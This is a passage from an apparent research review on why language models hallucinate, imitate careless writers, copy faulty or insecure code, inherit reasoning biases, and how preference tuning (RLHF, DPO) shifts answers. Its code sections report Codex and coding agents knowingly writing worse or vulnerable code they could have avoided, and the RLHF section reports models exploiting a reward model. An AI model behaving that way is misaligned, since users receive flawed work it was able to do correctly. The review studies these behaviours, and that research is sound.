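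One possible cause is that the model represents the task badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each and must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. GPT-3's failure at multiplication is another example of this cause.

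Limited memory is another possible cause. Guo and Li analysed a model that only has to recognise a finite list of random facts and may treat everything else as false (*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, 2026). The model never has to guess about unseen facts, so the argument from singletons doesn't apply. They proved that if true facts are rare among plausible statements and memory is limited, the model minimises loss by giving every true fact and some false ones the same high confidence. Forgetting some facts, or being unsure about all of them, would use the memory less efficiently.

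According to Guo and Li's formula, a memory that accepts every true fact needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact to limit the share of false statements it accepts to ε. A limit of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits per fact, and one in a million takes about 20. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models they trained on random strings and in larger models they tuned on made-up identifiers and the ISBNs of real books. A large model can in principle store far more than this, but random facts compete for capacity with grammar and other regularities that lower the loss more.

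### How well the assumptions hold

Real training text contains errors. Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise the error rate above the minimum they derive, which is plausible but unproven. They also assume that the set of plausible texts is finite, but this matters little. Although most possible strings are gibberish, the theorem still holds if gibberish counts as an error and never appears in the judging task. The theorem on singletons also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, as with dates in a fixed format.

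The assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern is more restrictive. Kalai and Vempala's version treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this makes scientific discovery practically impossible for any learning algorithm, because so few unseen statements are true. In science, though, existing knowledge makes some new claims much more plausible than others. If each claim a model proposes has an even chance of being true, the model should make one discovery for every hallucination.

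Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models whose training data contained more facts seen only once recovered more correct answers that were absent from the data. The singleton rate therefore indicates how much a model will produce that is not in its training text, but how often those answers are right depends on the subject. The original assumption is reasonable for birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn.

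The calibration assumption follows from the training objective. If the texts above the threshold received too much probability in total, scaling their probabilities down slightly would lower the cross-entropy loss. δ equals the slope of the loss under such scaling, so it is zero for a model that has reached a minimum of the loss and is flexible enough to make this adjustment. Measurements on the base version of GPT-4 are consistent with this argument, though they cover only multiple-choice questions.

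Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, they proved that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost always hallucinate, calibrated or not, and that more data alone doesn't prevent this. Calibration matters because it forces a model to give such statements some probability when the training text is incomplete. A badly calibrated model can avoid hallucinating, but only if it produces nothing outside its training data. But they keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

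In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the theory by training bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements that each listed a film's title, two actors, director, genre and year. They varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once by changing how often each film was repeated. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Calibration also got worse, so a hallucination rate below the share of facts that appeared once is consistent with the theory. Because the size of the effect varied between types of model, they tested only the direction of the relationship.

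They also deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some training examples. When they tuned T5-Small on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, repetition at the end increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%. Poor calibration evidently makes fewer hallucinations possible but does not guarantee a reduction. All the models were small, already pretrained transformers, so the results are weak evidence about pretraining at the scale of current models. Kalai and Vempala were the paper's reviewers.

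### Whether hallucination is inevitable

heise online's *OpenAI Paper* told readers that, according to OpenAI, hallucinations "cannot be avoided". The OpenAI article that it summarised lists this as a misconception, on the grounds that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, give a simple counterexample. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer what it covers and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never hallucinate.

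Such a program is consistent with Theorem 1 because it is badly calibrated. Suppose writers in the source text say "I don't know" in 5% of their answers about birthdays, and a model says it every time. "I don't know" is then the only answer above the threshold. The model gives it a probability of 1 and the source gives it 0.05, so δ is 0.95. The rule rejects every true date, which makes the misclassification rate 0.475. Subtracting δ from twice that rate leaves 0, so the theorem no longer requires any errors.

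The proof therefore applies to models that predict text well, as pretrained models do, and does not rule out teaching them to abstain in later training. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain in tuned models partly to tests that reward guessing. Guo and Li's result, however, limits how well abstention can work. A model with too little memory will assign some false statements as much confidence as true ones, so its confidence cannot be used to decide when to abstain. A stricter confidence threshold would make it reject true facts as well. Looking the answer up in an external source avoids the problem, since the model no longer has to store the fact.

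### Telling inherited errors from invented ones

Asking the same question again often helps distinguish a false answer the model copied from one it made up. A common misconception has a high probability, so it should recur across samples and in other models trained on similar text. An invented detail should change from sample to sample, because the probability is spread over many alternatives.

Two samples can be far more likely to repeat the same myth than to make the same wrong guess. In the invented collection about knuckle cracking, where 60% of the documents repeated the myth, two independent samples from an optimal predictor would both state the myth 36% of the time. Two random guesses at a birthday would give the same wrong date only about 0.3% of the time.

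Published examples fit this pattern, although they come from tuned models. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They gave three different titles and dated them 2002, 2005 and 2007, but the correct year is 2001. By contrast, every model that Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested in Basque repeated the same myth about earthworms.

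Uzunoglu and colleagues use the same idea to estimate how much of a model's new output is arbitrary invention, which recurs less often across samples than plausible conjectures do. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues used it to filter answers. They sampled two answers to each of 4,326 factual questions and had the model abstain when the two disagreed, which reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%. The model had judged these remaining wrong answers consistent with a second attempt. The questions mostly concern obscure facts, not popular myths, so recurrence alone is weak evidence of copying.

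An invented error can recur for several reasons. Greedy decoding repeats any answer, so testing whether an error recurs requires sampling. Guo and Li's analysis implies that a single model can be as confident in a particular false statement as in a fact. Which false statement should depend on how that model happened to store its facts, so comparing separately trained models is a better check than sampling one model many times. But separately trained models can also share an error without having copied it. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly. People rarely make that mistake in writing, so the likelier cause is that all these models read text as tokens, not letters. Where the training text is public, searching it for the false claim is the most direct way to find out whether a model could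 have copied it.

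## Which human mistakes appear: imitated writers, faulty code and biased reasoning

A base model's training text comes from both careful and careless writers, and the prompt affects which of them the output resembles. The output can therefore repeat human misconceptions. Models also continue faulty code with more faulty code, and some show biases that psychologists first found in people's choices and reasoning.

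### Continuing as the same kind of writer

If the training text comes from several types of writer, the best prediction of a continuation y after a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(w | x) p(y | x, w),

where the sum runs over the types of writer. Here p(w | x) is the probability that a writer of type w produced the prompt, and p(y | x, w) is the probability that such a writer would continue with y. The model doesn't need an explicit list of types. To reach a low loss, it only needs probabilities close to this average.

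Suppose half of the functions in a collection of programs come from careful programmers, who make a mistake in 2% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who make a mistake in 30%. With no context, the next function has a 16% chance of containing a mistake. One faulty function in the prompt raises the probability that the programmer is careless from 50% to 94%, and the chance of a mistake in the next function to 28%. Five correct functions lower that chance to 6%, which is still three times the careful programmers' rate. An optimal predictor that samples its output therefore writes some faulty functions even after a flawless prompt.

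According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models can infer the beliefs, intentions and goals of a text's likely author. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a recent version of the idea, the Persona Selection Model, in which a model constantly selects the persona that best fits the context because pretraining rewarded it for writing as the author of each text. The same paper cites an experiment in which a model adopted a person's persona when the prompt contained only harmless biographical questions and answers about that person and never identified them.

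### Whether models group truthful writers together

A model that only tracked which claims are common in which contexts would have to learn the truth about each subject separately. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models can do better by grouping writers. News organisations such as the BBC and the New York Times share a formal style and many beliefs, so a model could treat them as one "truthful persona" and predict that a writer in that style will be right about other subjects too. This can only work if truthful writers share recognisable features.

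Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a tuned model, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. They trained a simple classifier on Alpaca's internal activations as it processed TruthfulQA questions, before it began to answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, which was better than chance but far from reliable.

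Joshi and colleagues then tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. According to human graders, the share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58%. Tuning on a quarter as many questions produced the same improvement. Tuning on false answers lowered the share to 7%, and tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it. The questions concern unrelated facts, so Alpaca could hardly have learned the test answers from the training ones. Joshi and colleagues concluded that tuning had selected a truthful persona the model already had.

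Part of that improvement may come from learning to say "no" more often, which TruthfulQA rewards. Joshi and colleagues acknowledged this and also tested Alpaca on 83 misconception questions from another benchmark. Tuning on true answers raised truthfulness on these questions from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%, a clear difference. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

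A more controlled experiment trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation was labeled with a "writer", and each operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 for one writer and 1 for another. For some writers, the training data left out one operator. When the data included a group of writers who were truthful about every operator, the model used the true meaning of the missing operator for a writer who was truthful about the other three. When the other writers were each truthful about different operators, the model used the false meaning even for the most truthful of the writers with a missing operator. The most similar writer in the training data had used the false meaning for that operator.

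Joshi and colleagues could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations just before it answered, with 79% to 100% accuracy. The model had apparently computed both and selected one depending on the writer. If large models work the same way, supervised fine-tuning could make them more truthful just by changing which answer they select. But real documents don't label their writers, and truthful people disagree more than the truthful writers in this experiment, who agreed about nearly everything.

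Later work suggests that the grouping is incomplete. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* cites a 2026 finding by Ying and colleagues that models represent truth with different internal patterns, some of which apply to many subjects and others to only one. Joshi and colleagues had seen a hint of this when their classifier did much better on economics than on stereotypes.

### Faulty code in the prompt

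Code is a good test of imitation because running a program shows whether it works. In 2021, OpenAI trained Codex to predict code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Codex was not tuned as an assistant, so it counts as a base model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave Codex programming problems preceded by examples that were either correct or subtly wrong. The wrong examples contained common mistakes, such as a loop that runs once too often or a single mistyped character, and usually still ran.

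Codex wrote worse code after faulty examples, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, as McKenzie and colleagues note, but the gap between prompts with and without faulty examples also grew, so the larger models had a stronger tendency to match the quality of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues called this a misalignment, meaning that the model could do what the user wanted but didn't. It could write better code, as it did after correct examples. They thought it unlikely that the faulty code had worsened the model's output much just by being unusual, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code. They also predicted that models would continue insecure code with insecure code and would introduce some flaws even after fairly good prompts.

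Mistakes inside the unfinished function itself reduce accuracy far more, but they are weaker evidence of imitation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four code models. They completed 41% to 55% of functions correctly when the opening lines were sound, but at most 3% when those lines contained a potential bug, which was worse than the 4% to 9% they managed with no opening lines. To succeed with the buggy lines, a model had to notice the problem and work around it. The paper suggests that the models overlooked small changes or had seen few examples of such workarounds, and neither explanation involves imitating a careless programmer.

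Models can also reproduce a known bug when the code before it is correct. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs that programmers had since fixed in public Java projects. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with the buggy and corrected versions. On average, the models wrote about as many lines resembling the bug (149) as the correction (151). GPT-4o reproduced the exact bug 152 times and the exact correction 151 times.

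According to the paper's abstract, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the counts in its results table give 415 out of 1,043, or about 40%. Guo and colleagues attribute these matches to memorised training data, which probably contained both the buggy and fixed versions. That is plausible for GPT-4o, where 83% of the bugs matched. It is less certain for the smaller models, where 15% to 29% did, because a natural slip can produce the same line without memorisation. In one example, a programmer had typed "p1" where "p2" belonged, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

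The most direct follow-up to the Codex experiment tests current coding agents, which are tuned models that explore and edit a project's files. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the existing code. In one part of the study, agents including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 96 web applications in projects that already contained unrelated applications. When the existing applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4% lower on average than in projects with no existing applications.

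The effect was much larger in the other part, which used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The agents had to fill in a missing piece of code, and similar code elsewhere in the project either contained a necessary safety check or lacked it. The average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. Instructions to be careful about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in about 70% of cases, so, as with Codex, the problem was not mainly a lack of ability.

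In Sun and colleagues' results, the agents also seem to have used specific pieces of code as templates, rather than imitating a careless programmer in general. Vulnerabilities of a kind that could not occur in the new application had little effect, whereas general carelessness should have made any nearby vulnerability lower the quality of the agents' work. In 76.5% of cases, the agents explained their vulnerable choice by pointing to similar code elsewhere. Developers usually want new code to follow a project's existing patterns, so tuning may even encourage this copying.

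An experiment with untidy code supports the same conclusion. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) compared pairs of projects that behaved identically but differed in cleanliness. In 660 trials, Claude Code completed its tasks equally often in both, although it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on the cleaner code. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools and had no obvious interest in finding that untidiness doesn't affect success.

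Evidence from ordinary prose is harder to interpret, because a faulty prompt could lead a model either to imitate a less able writer or to misunderstand the request. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that less fluent English prompts get lower-quality answers, which fits both explanations. In *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), errors in the prompt often made models follow the instructions less well without making the translations worse, so misunderstanding seems the better explanation there.

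### When a model can beat the people it imitates

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can outperform every person whose work it was trained on, but only under certain conditions. With ordinary sampling, an optimal predictor reproduces the mix of its writers' answers, so its expected score is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best writer's. A low temperature can lift this limit because it favours the most common answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the writers.

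Suppose each writer has a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, independently of the others. With sampling, the model is right about 60% of the time, like a single writer. With greedy decoding, it gives the majority answer, which is right about 75% of the time if the training text contains 11 writers' answers, 98% of the time with 101, and almost always with thousands. But if 60% of the writers share a misconception, as in the knuckle-cracking example, the majority answer is always wrong, however many writers there are.

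A majority vote can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Two writers might each always answer correctly in one field and pick at random from ten possible answers in the other's field. If the questions divide equally between the fields, each writer scores 55%. On any question, 55% of the answers in the text are right, and each wrong answer accounts for only 5%, so a model with greedy decoding scores 100%.

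Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. At higher temperatures, the models did not surpass the players they were trained on. In an analysis of games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders that different players make at different moments.

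A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves vary less, so there are fewer scattered mistakes to cancel out. Moves in common positions did vary less in that model's training games, but they could measure this only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle of a game. They also stress that removing errors in this way doesn't show that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

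In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the removal of errors "skill denoising" and distinguish it from "skill selection" and "skill generalization". They used simulated experts with different knowledge and found that several kinds of diversity in the training data help a model surpass its sources.

### Biased choices and reasoning

People make some reasoning errors so regularly that a majority vote would not remove them. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested base and tuned models for three of these errors.

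Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; therefore some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be other kinds of gem. People accept it more readily than an argument of the same form about invented things called "zint" and "thade". Itzhak and colleagues note that Dasgupta and colleagues observed this bias in a pretrained model in 2022.

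The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one that is worth more on average. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. But when both chances are divided by four, people tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The relative value of the options hasn't changed, so a consistent chooser would pick the same prize both times.

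In the decoy effect, an option that nobody should want changes how people choose between two others. A shopper might prefer a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 to a $350 phone with a rating of 60. Adding a third phone that is worse than the $350 one in every respect makes the $350 phone look better, and some shoppers switch to it.

Itzhak and colleagues gave each model a neutral version of every task and a version designed to trigger the bias. For the decoy and certainty effects, the bias score is how much more often the model picks the option that the bias favours in the second version. A score of 1 is the strongest possible human-like bias, and a negative score is a shift in the opposite direction. The two belief scores measure how much more accurately a model judges valid or invalid arguments when believability points to the right verdict, compared with arguments that use made-up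 words.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid | Decoy, expensive option | Decoy, cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 (tuned, with RLHF) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
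| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The certainty and belief scores were higher in every tuned model than in its base model, though the differences for T5's certainty score and DaVinci-002's score on valid arguments were not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. Flan-T5, for example, chose the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly raise that share.

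Low bias scores don't show that base models reason better, because a model can also score low by ignoring the content of the question. In the decoy tests, DaVinci almost always chose whichever option came last. The researchers put the options in every order, so the option that the bias favours came last in half of the two-option questions but a third of the three-option ones. Always choosing the last option therefore gives a score of about −0.17, close to DaVinci's actual scores. Within the GPT-3 family, accuracy on the belief task rose together with the bias scores, so a model may need some competence before it shows the bias. The researchers also measured the two groups differently, comparing the probabilities that base models gave to a list of possible answers but reading the tuned models' answers from their written text.

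Itzhak and colleagues added a few worked examples to the prompts to check whether the base models had scored low only because they hadn't understood the format. Scores stayed low except for Mistral, whose certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. Mistral's base model could therefore already show at least one bias that had seemed to come from tuning.

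### Whether biases follow the base model or the tuning data

These biases might come from the tuning data, for instance because people wrote many of the example answers, or tuning might bring out tendencies that pretraining had already created. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations by swapping the tuning data of two base models, a method they call cross-tuning.

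The base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's developers had tuned it on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. The published tuned versions differed from each other. On believable valid arguments, for example, tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and Flan-T5 scored 0.50, although both base models were close to zero.

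Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing 12 tuned models. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added parameters. When they tuned each base model on its original dataset, it achieved at least 85% of the published version's gain on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

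They tested 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark with 1,000 test cases per bias, most of them set in business. The other two were the certainty effect and the score for valid arguments from the 2023 study. In one benchmark test of anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number), a manager has to choose what share of some equipment to allocate. The version designed to trigger the bias opens with a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

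Bias scores varied with the random seed, which a single training run would not show. When OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2, its scores for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on the three runs. Bias patterns averaged over seeds correlated only moderately with those of the published models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. For about a third of the biases, the combined result across seeds did not match the published model's.

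The swap had a clear result for valid arguments but not for certainty:

| Base model and tuning data | Belief, valid (three seeds) | Certainty (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 |
| T5, Flan | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 |

On valid arguments, every model built on OLMo scored below zero and every model built on T5 scored above zero, regardless of the data. Certainty scores changed sign between seeds in three of the four combinations of model and data.

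Itzhak and colleagues compared all the biases at once by treating each model's scores as a point in space and measuring how well different groupings fit the points. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of a group are close to each other and far from other groups. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, by tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without information about how they were made also scored 0.104. When the researchers used scores for individual scenarios instead of averages, the algorithm's groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

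The base model had more influence than the choice between these two datasets, but the groups overlapped considerably (silhouette 0.104). Models with the same base were on average 1.18 units apart, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. Tuning data also had some effect, which was statistically significant in the scenario-level comparison.

The pattern also held in six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. Their developers had tuned all the parameters on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping these models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 when grouping them by tuning data. This makes it less likely that LoRA caused the main result by limiting how far tuning could change the models.

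Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining, but this conclusion is stronger than their experiment supports. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, and any of these could produce different bias patterns. To show that human text was responsible, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues ruled out as too expensive. The stable difference on valid arguments could reflect human reasoning in the training text or some other difference in how the two models process a question.

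The comparison also cannot detect effects that both datasets share. If Tulu-2 and Flan each strengthened the same bias by the same amount in every model, the distances between models would stay the same. The 2025 result is therefore compatible with the 2023 finding that tuning strengthens biases. Tuning may make biases visible, while the base model influences which ones appear and in which direction. Itzhak and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on the models they tuned, so the experiment doesn't test what preference tuning adds. The best evidence on that from these two studies is the rise in the certainty score from 0.24 in DaVinci-002 to 0.67 in DaVinci-003, but OpenAI has not published exactly how those two models differ.

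## How tuning on human preferences changes what a model says

Supervised fine-tuning changes the training text but keeps the pretraining objective, so the model still learns by predicting what someone wrote. Preference tuning changes the objective to raising the probability of answers that judges prefer. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show why this matters with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

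### The InstructGPT procedure

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to produce the human data for InstructGPT. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and the contractors wrote others. For about 13,000 prompts, the contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers.

For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, most of which came from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. OpenAI used the pairs to train the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Its loss, averaged over the pairs, is

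−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the answer that the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a judge's chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The chance of preferring the answer with the higher reward is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. The reward therefore measures how consistently judges choose an answer, not how much better the answer is. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. OpenAI also prioritized helpfulness in the training data, and asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

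In the last stage, the model answered another 31,000 prompts, for which OpenAI collected no human judgements. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the model to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(d)].

Here E is an average, π gives probabilities under the model in training, π₀ gives them under the fine-tuned model that training started from, and d is a document from the pretraining text.

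The term with β penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. Its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π₀. Without this penalty, the model could learn to give unusual answers that the reward model scores highly only because nothing like them appeared in its training data. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an earlier project on summaries of Reddit posts, varied the strength of the penalty and found that weakening it too far made the summaries worse. One such summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

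The term with γ mixes pretraining text back into training. When Ouyang and colleagues left it out, the tuned model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and adding it greatly reduced these declines. Apart from its sign and weight, the term is the pretraining loss, so InstructGPT kept learning to predict ordinary web text, including any myths in it.

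### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt and with γ set to zero, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)].

To find its maximum, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, π₀ cancels out and

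J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π\*(y)].

Z doesn't depend on π, and the remaining sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so J is highest when π = π\*. The best possible tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). For any two answers, tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp((difference in reward)/β).

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, a true one and a common falsehood, and β is 0.5.

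| Starting probability of the true answer | Reward of the true answer minus reward of the falsehood | Probability ratio multiplied by | Probability of the true answer after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.007 |

In the first row, judges prefer the truth in 73% of comparisons, and tuning switches greedy decoding from always giving the falsehood to always giving the truth. In the second, judges can't tell the answers apart, so tuning doesn't change how common the inherited error is. In the third, judges prefer the falsehood in 62% of comparisons, which is enough to halve the probability of the truth. In the last, judges again prefer the truth in 73% of comparisons, but the true answer is so rare before tuning that it still appears in less than 1% of samples afterward.

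Tuning should therefore reduce an inherited error if judges notice it and the starting model already gives the right answer some probability. Many popular misconceptions meet both conditions, because people have also written corrections of them. InstructGPT scores higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which is consistent with this. A stranger's birthday usually meets neither, because the judge is unlikely to know it and the right date is only one of 365 candidates. Judges could still prefer "I don't know" to a wrong date, and the same formula would then apply to abstention.

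These numbers depend heavily on β, because a smaller β weakens the penalty and amplifies both the judges' knowledge and their mistakes. If β is 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000, and the true answer that started at 0.001 reaches 96%. But with the mistaken judges in the third row, the true answer would fall from 40% to below 0.5%.

### Direct preference optimization

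Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. Since r(y) = β ln[π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z, a model's own probabilities imply a reward for every answer. Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels out of the difference between their rewards. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

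−ln σ(β ln[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)]).

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the model's implied reward is higher for the rejected answer.

In theory, DPO has the same optimum as the penalised objective, so the table applies to it too. In practice, PPO can reinforce only answers that the model writes during training, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, which may include answers from other models. DPO's training data can therefore include a right answer that the model would hardly ever write itself.

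### What happens to rare right answers

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, which a model that learns from its own samples may never reach. If a true answer has a probability of 0.4, a set of four samples will include it 87% of the time. If its probability is 0.001, even a set of nine samples will include it less than 1% of the time, so a judge will rarely be able to prefer it.

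In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by rewarding models for writing one exact film quotation. One model wrote it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% of the time afterwards. Another model's rate rose only from 0.5% to 10%. A third, which never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, did not learn to write it.

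Training can make a correct but rare answer even less likely. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzle games in which a familiar tool usually works but the player sometimes has to switch to another. When the training games showed the right switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, the models did not learn it in any of 90 reinforcement learning runs. The runs reduced the already small probability of the right switch by between a quarter and a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards.

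The algorithm in these experiments compares groups of attempts at the same problem. The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning attempt that used it. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance. An answer with a probability of 0.001 would need about 2,200 groups of 16 attempts to reach that threshold, though Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the threshold varies with the training settings and the size of the model. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

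*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on real facts. Three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters received further reinforcement learning on factual questions, rewarding only correct answers. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On Natural Questions, one of the benchmarks, accuracy rose from 21–30% to 34–46%, although no test question concerned a fact from the training questions. DPO added at most 1.5 points.

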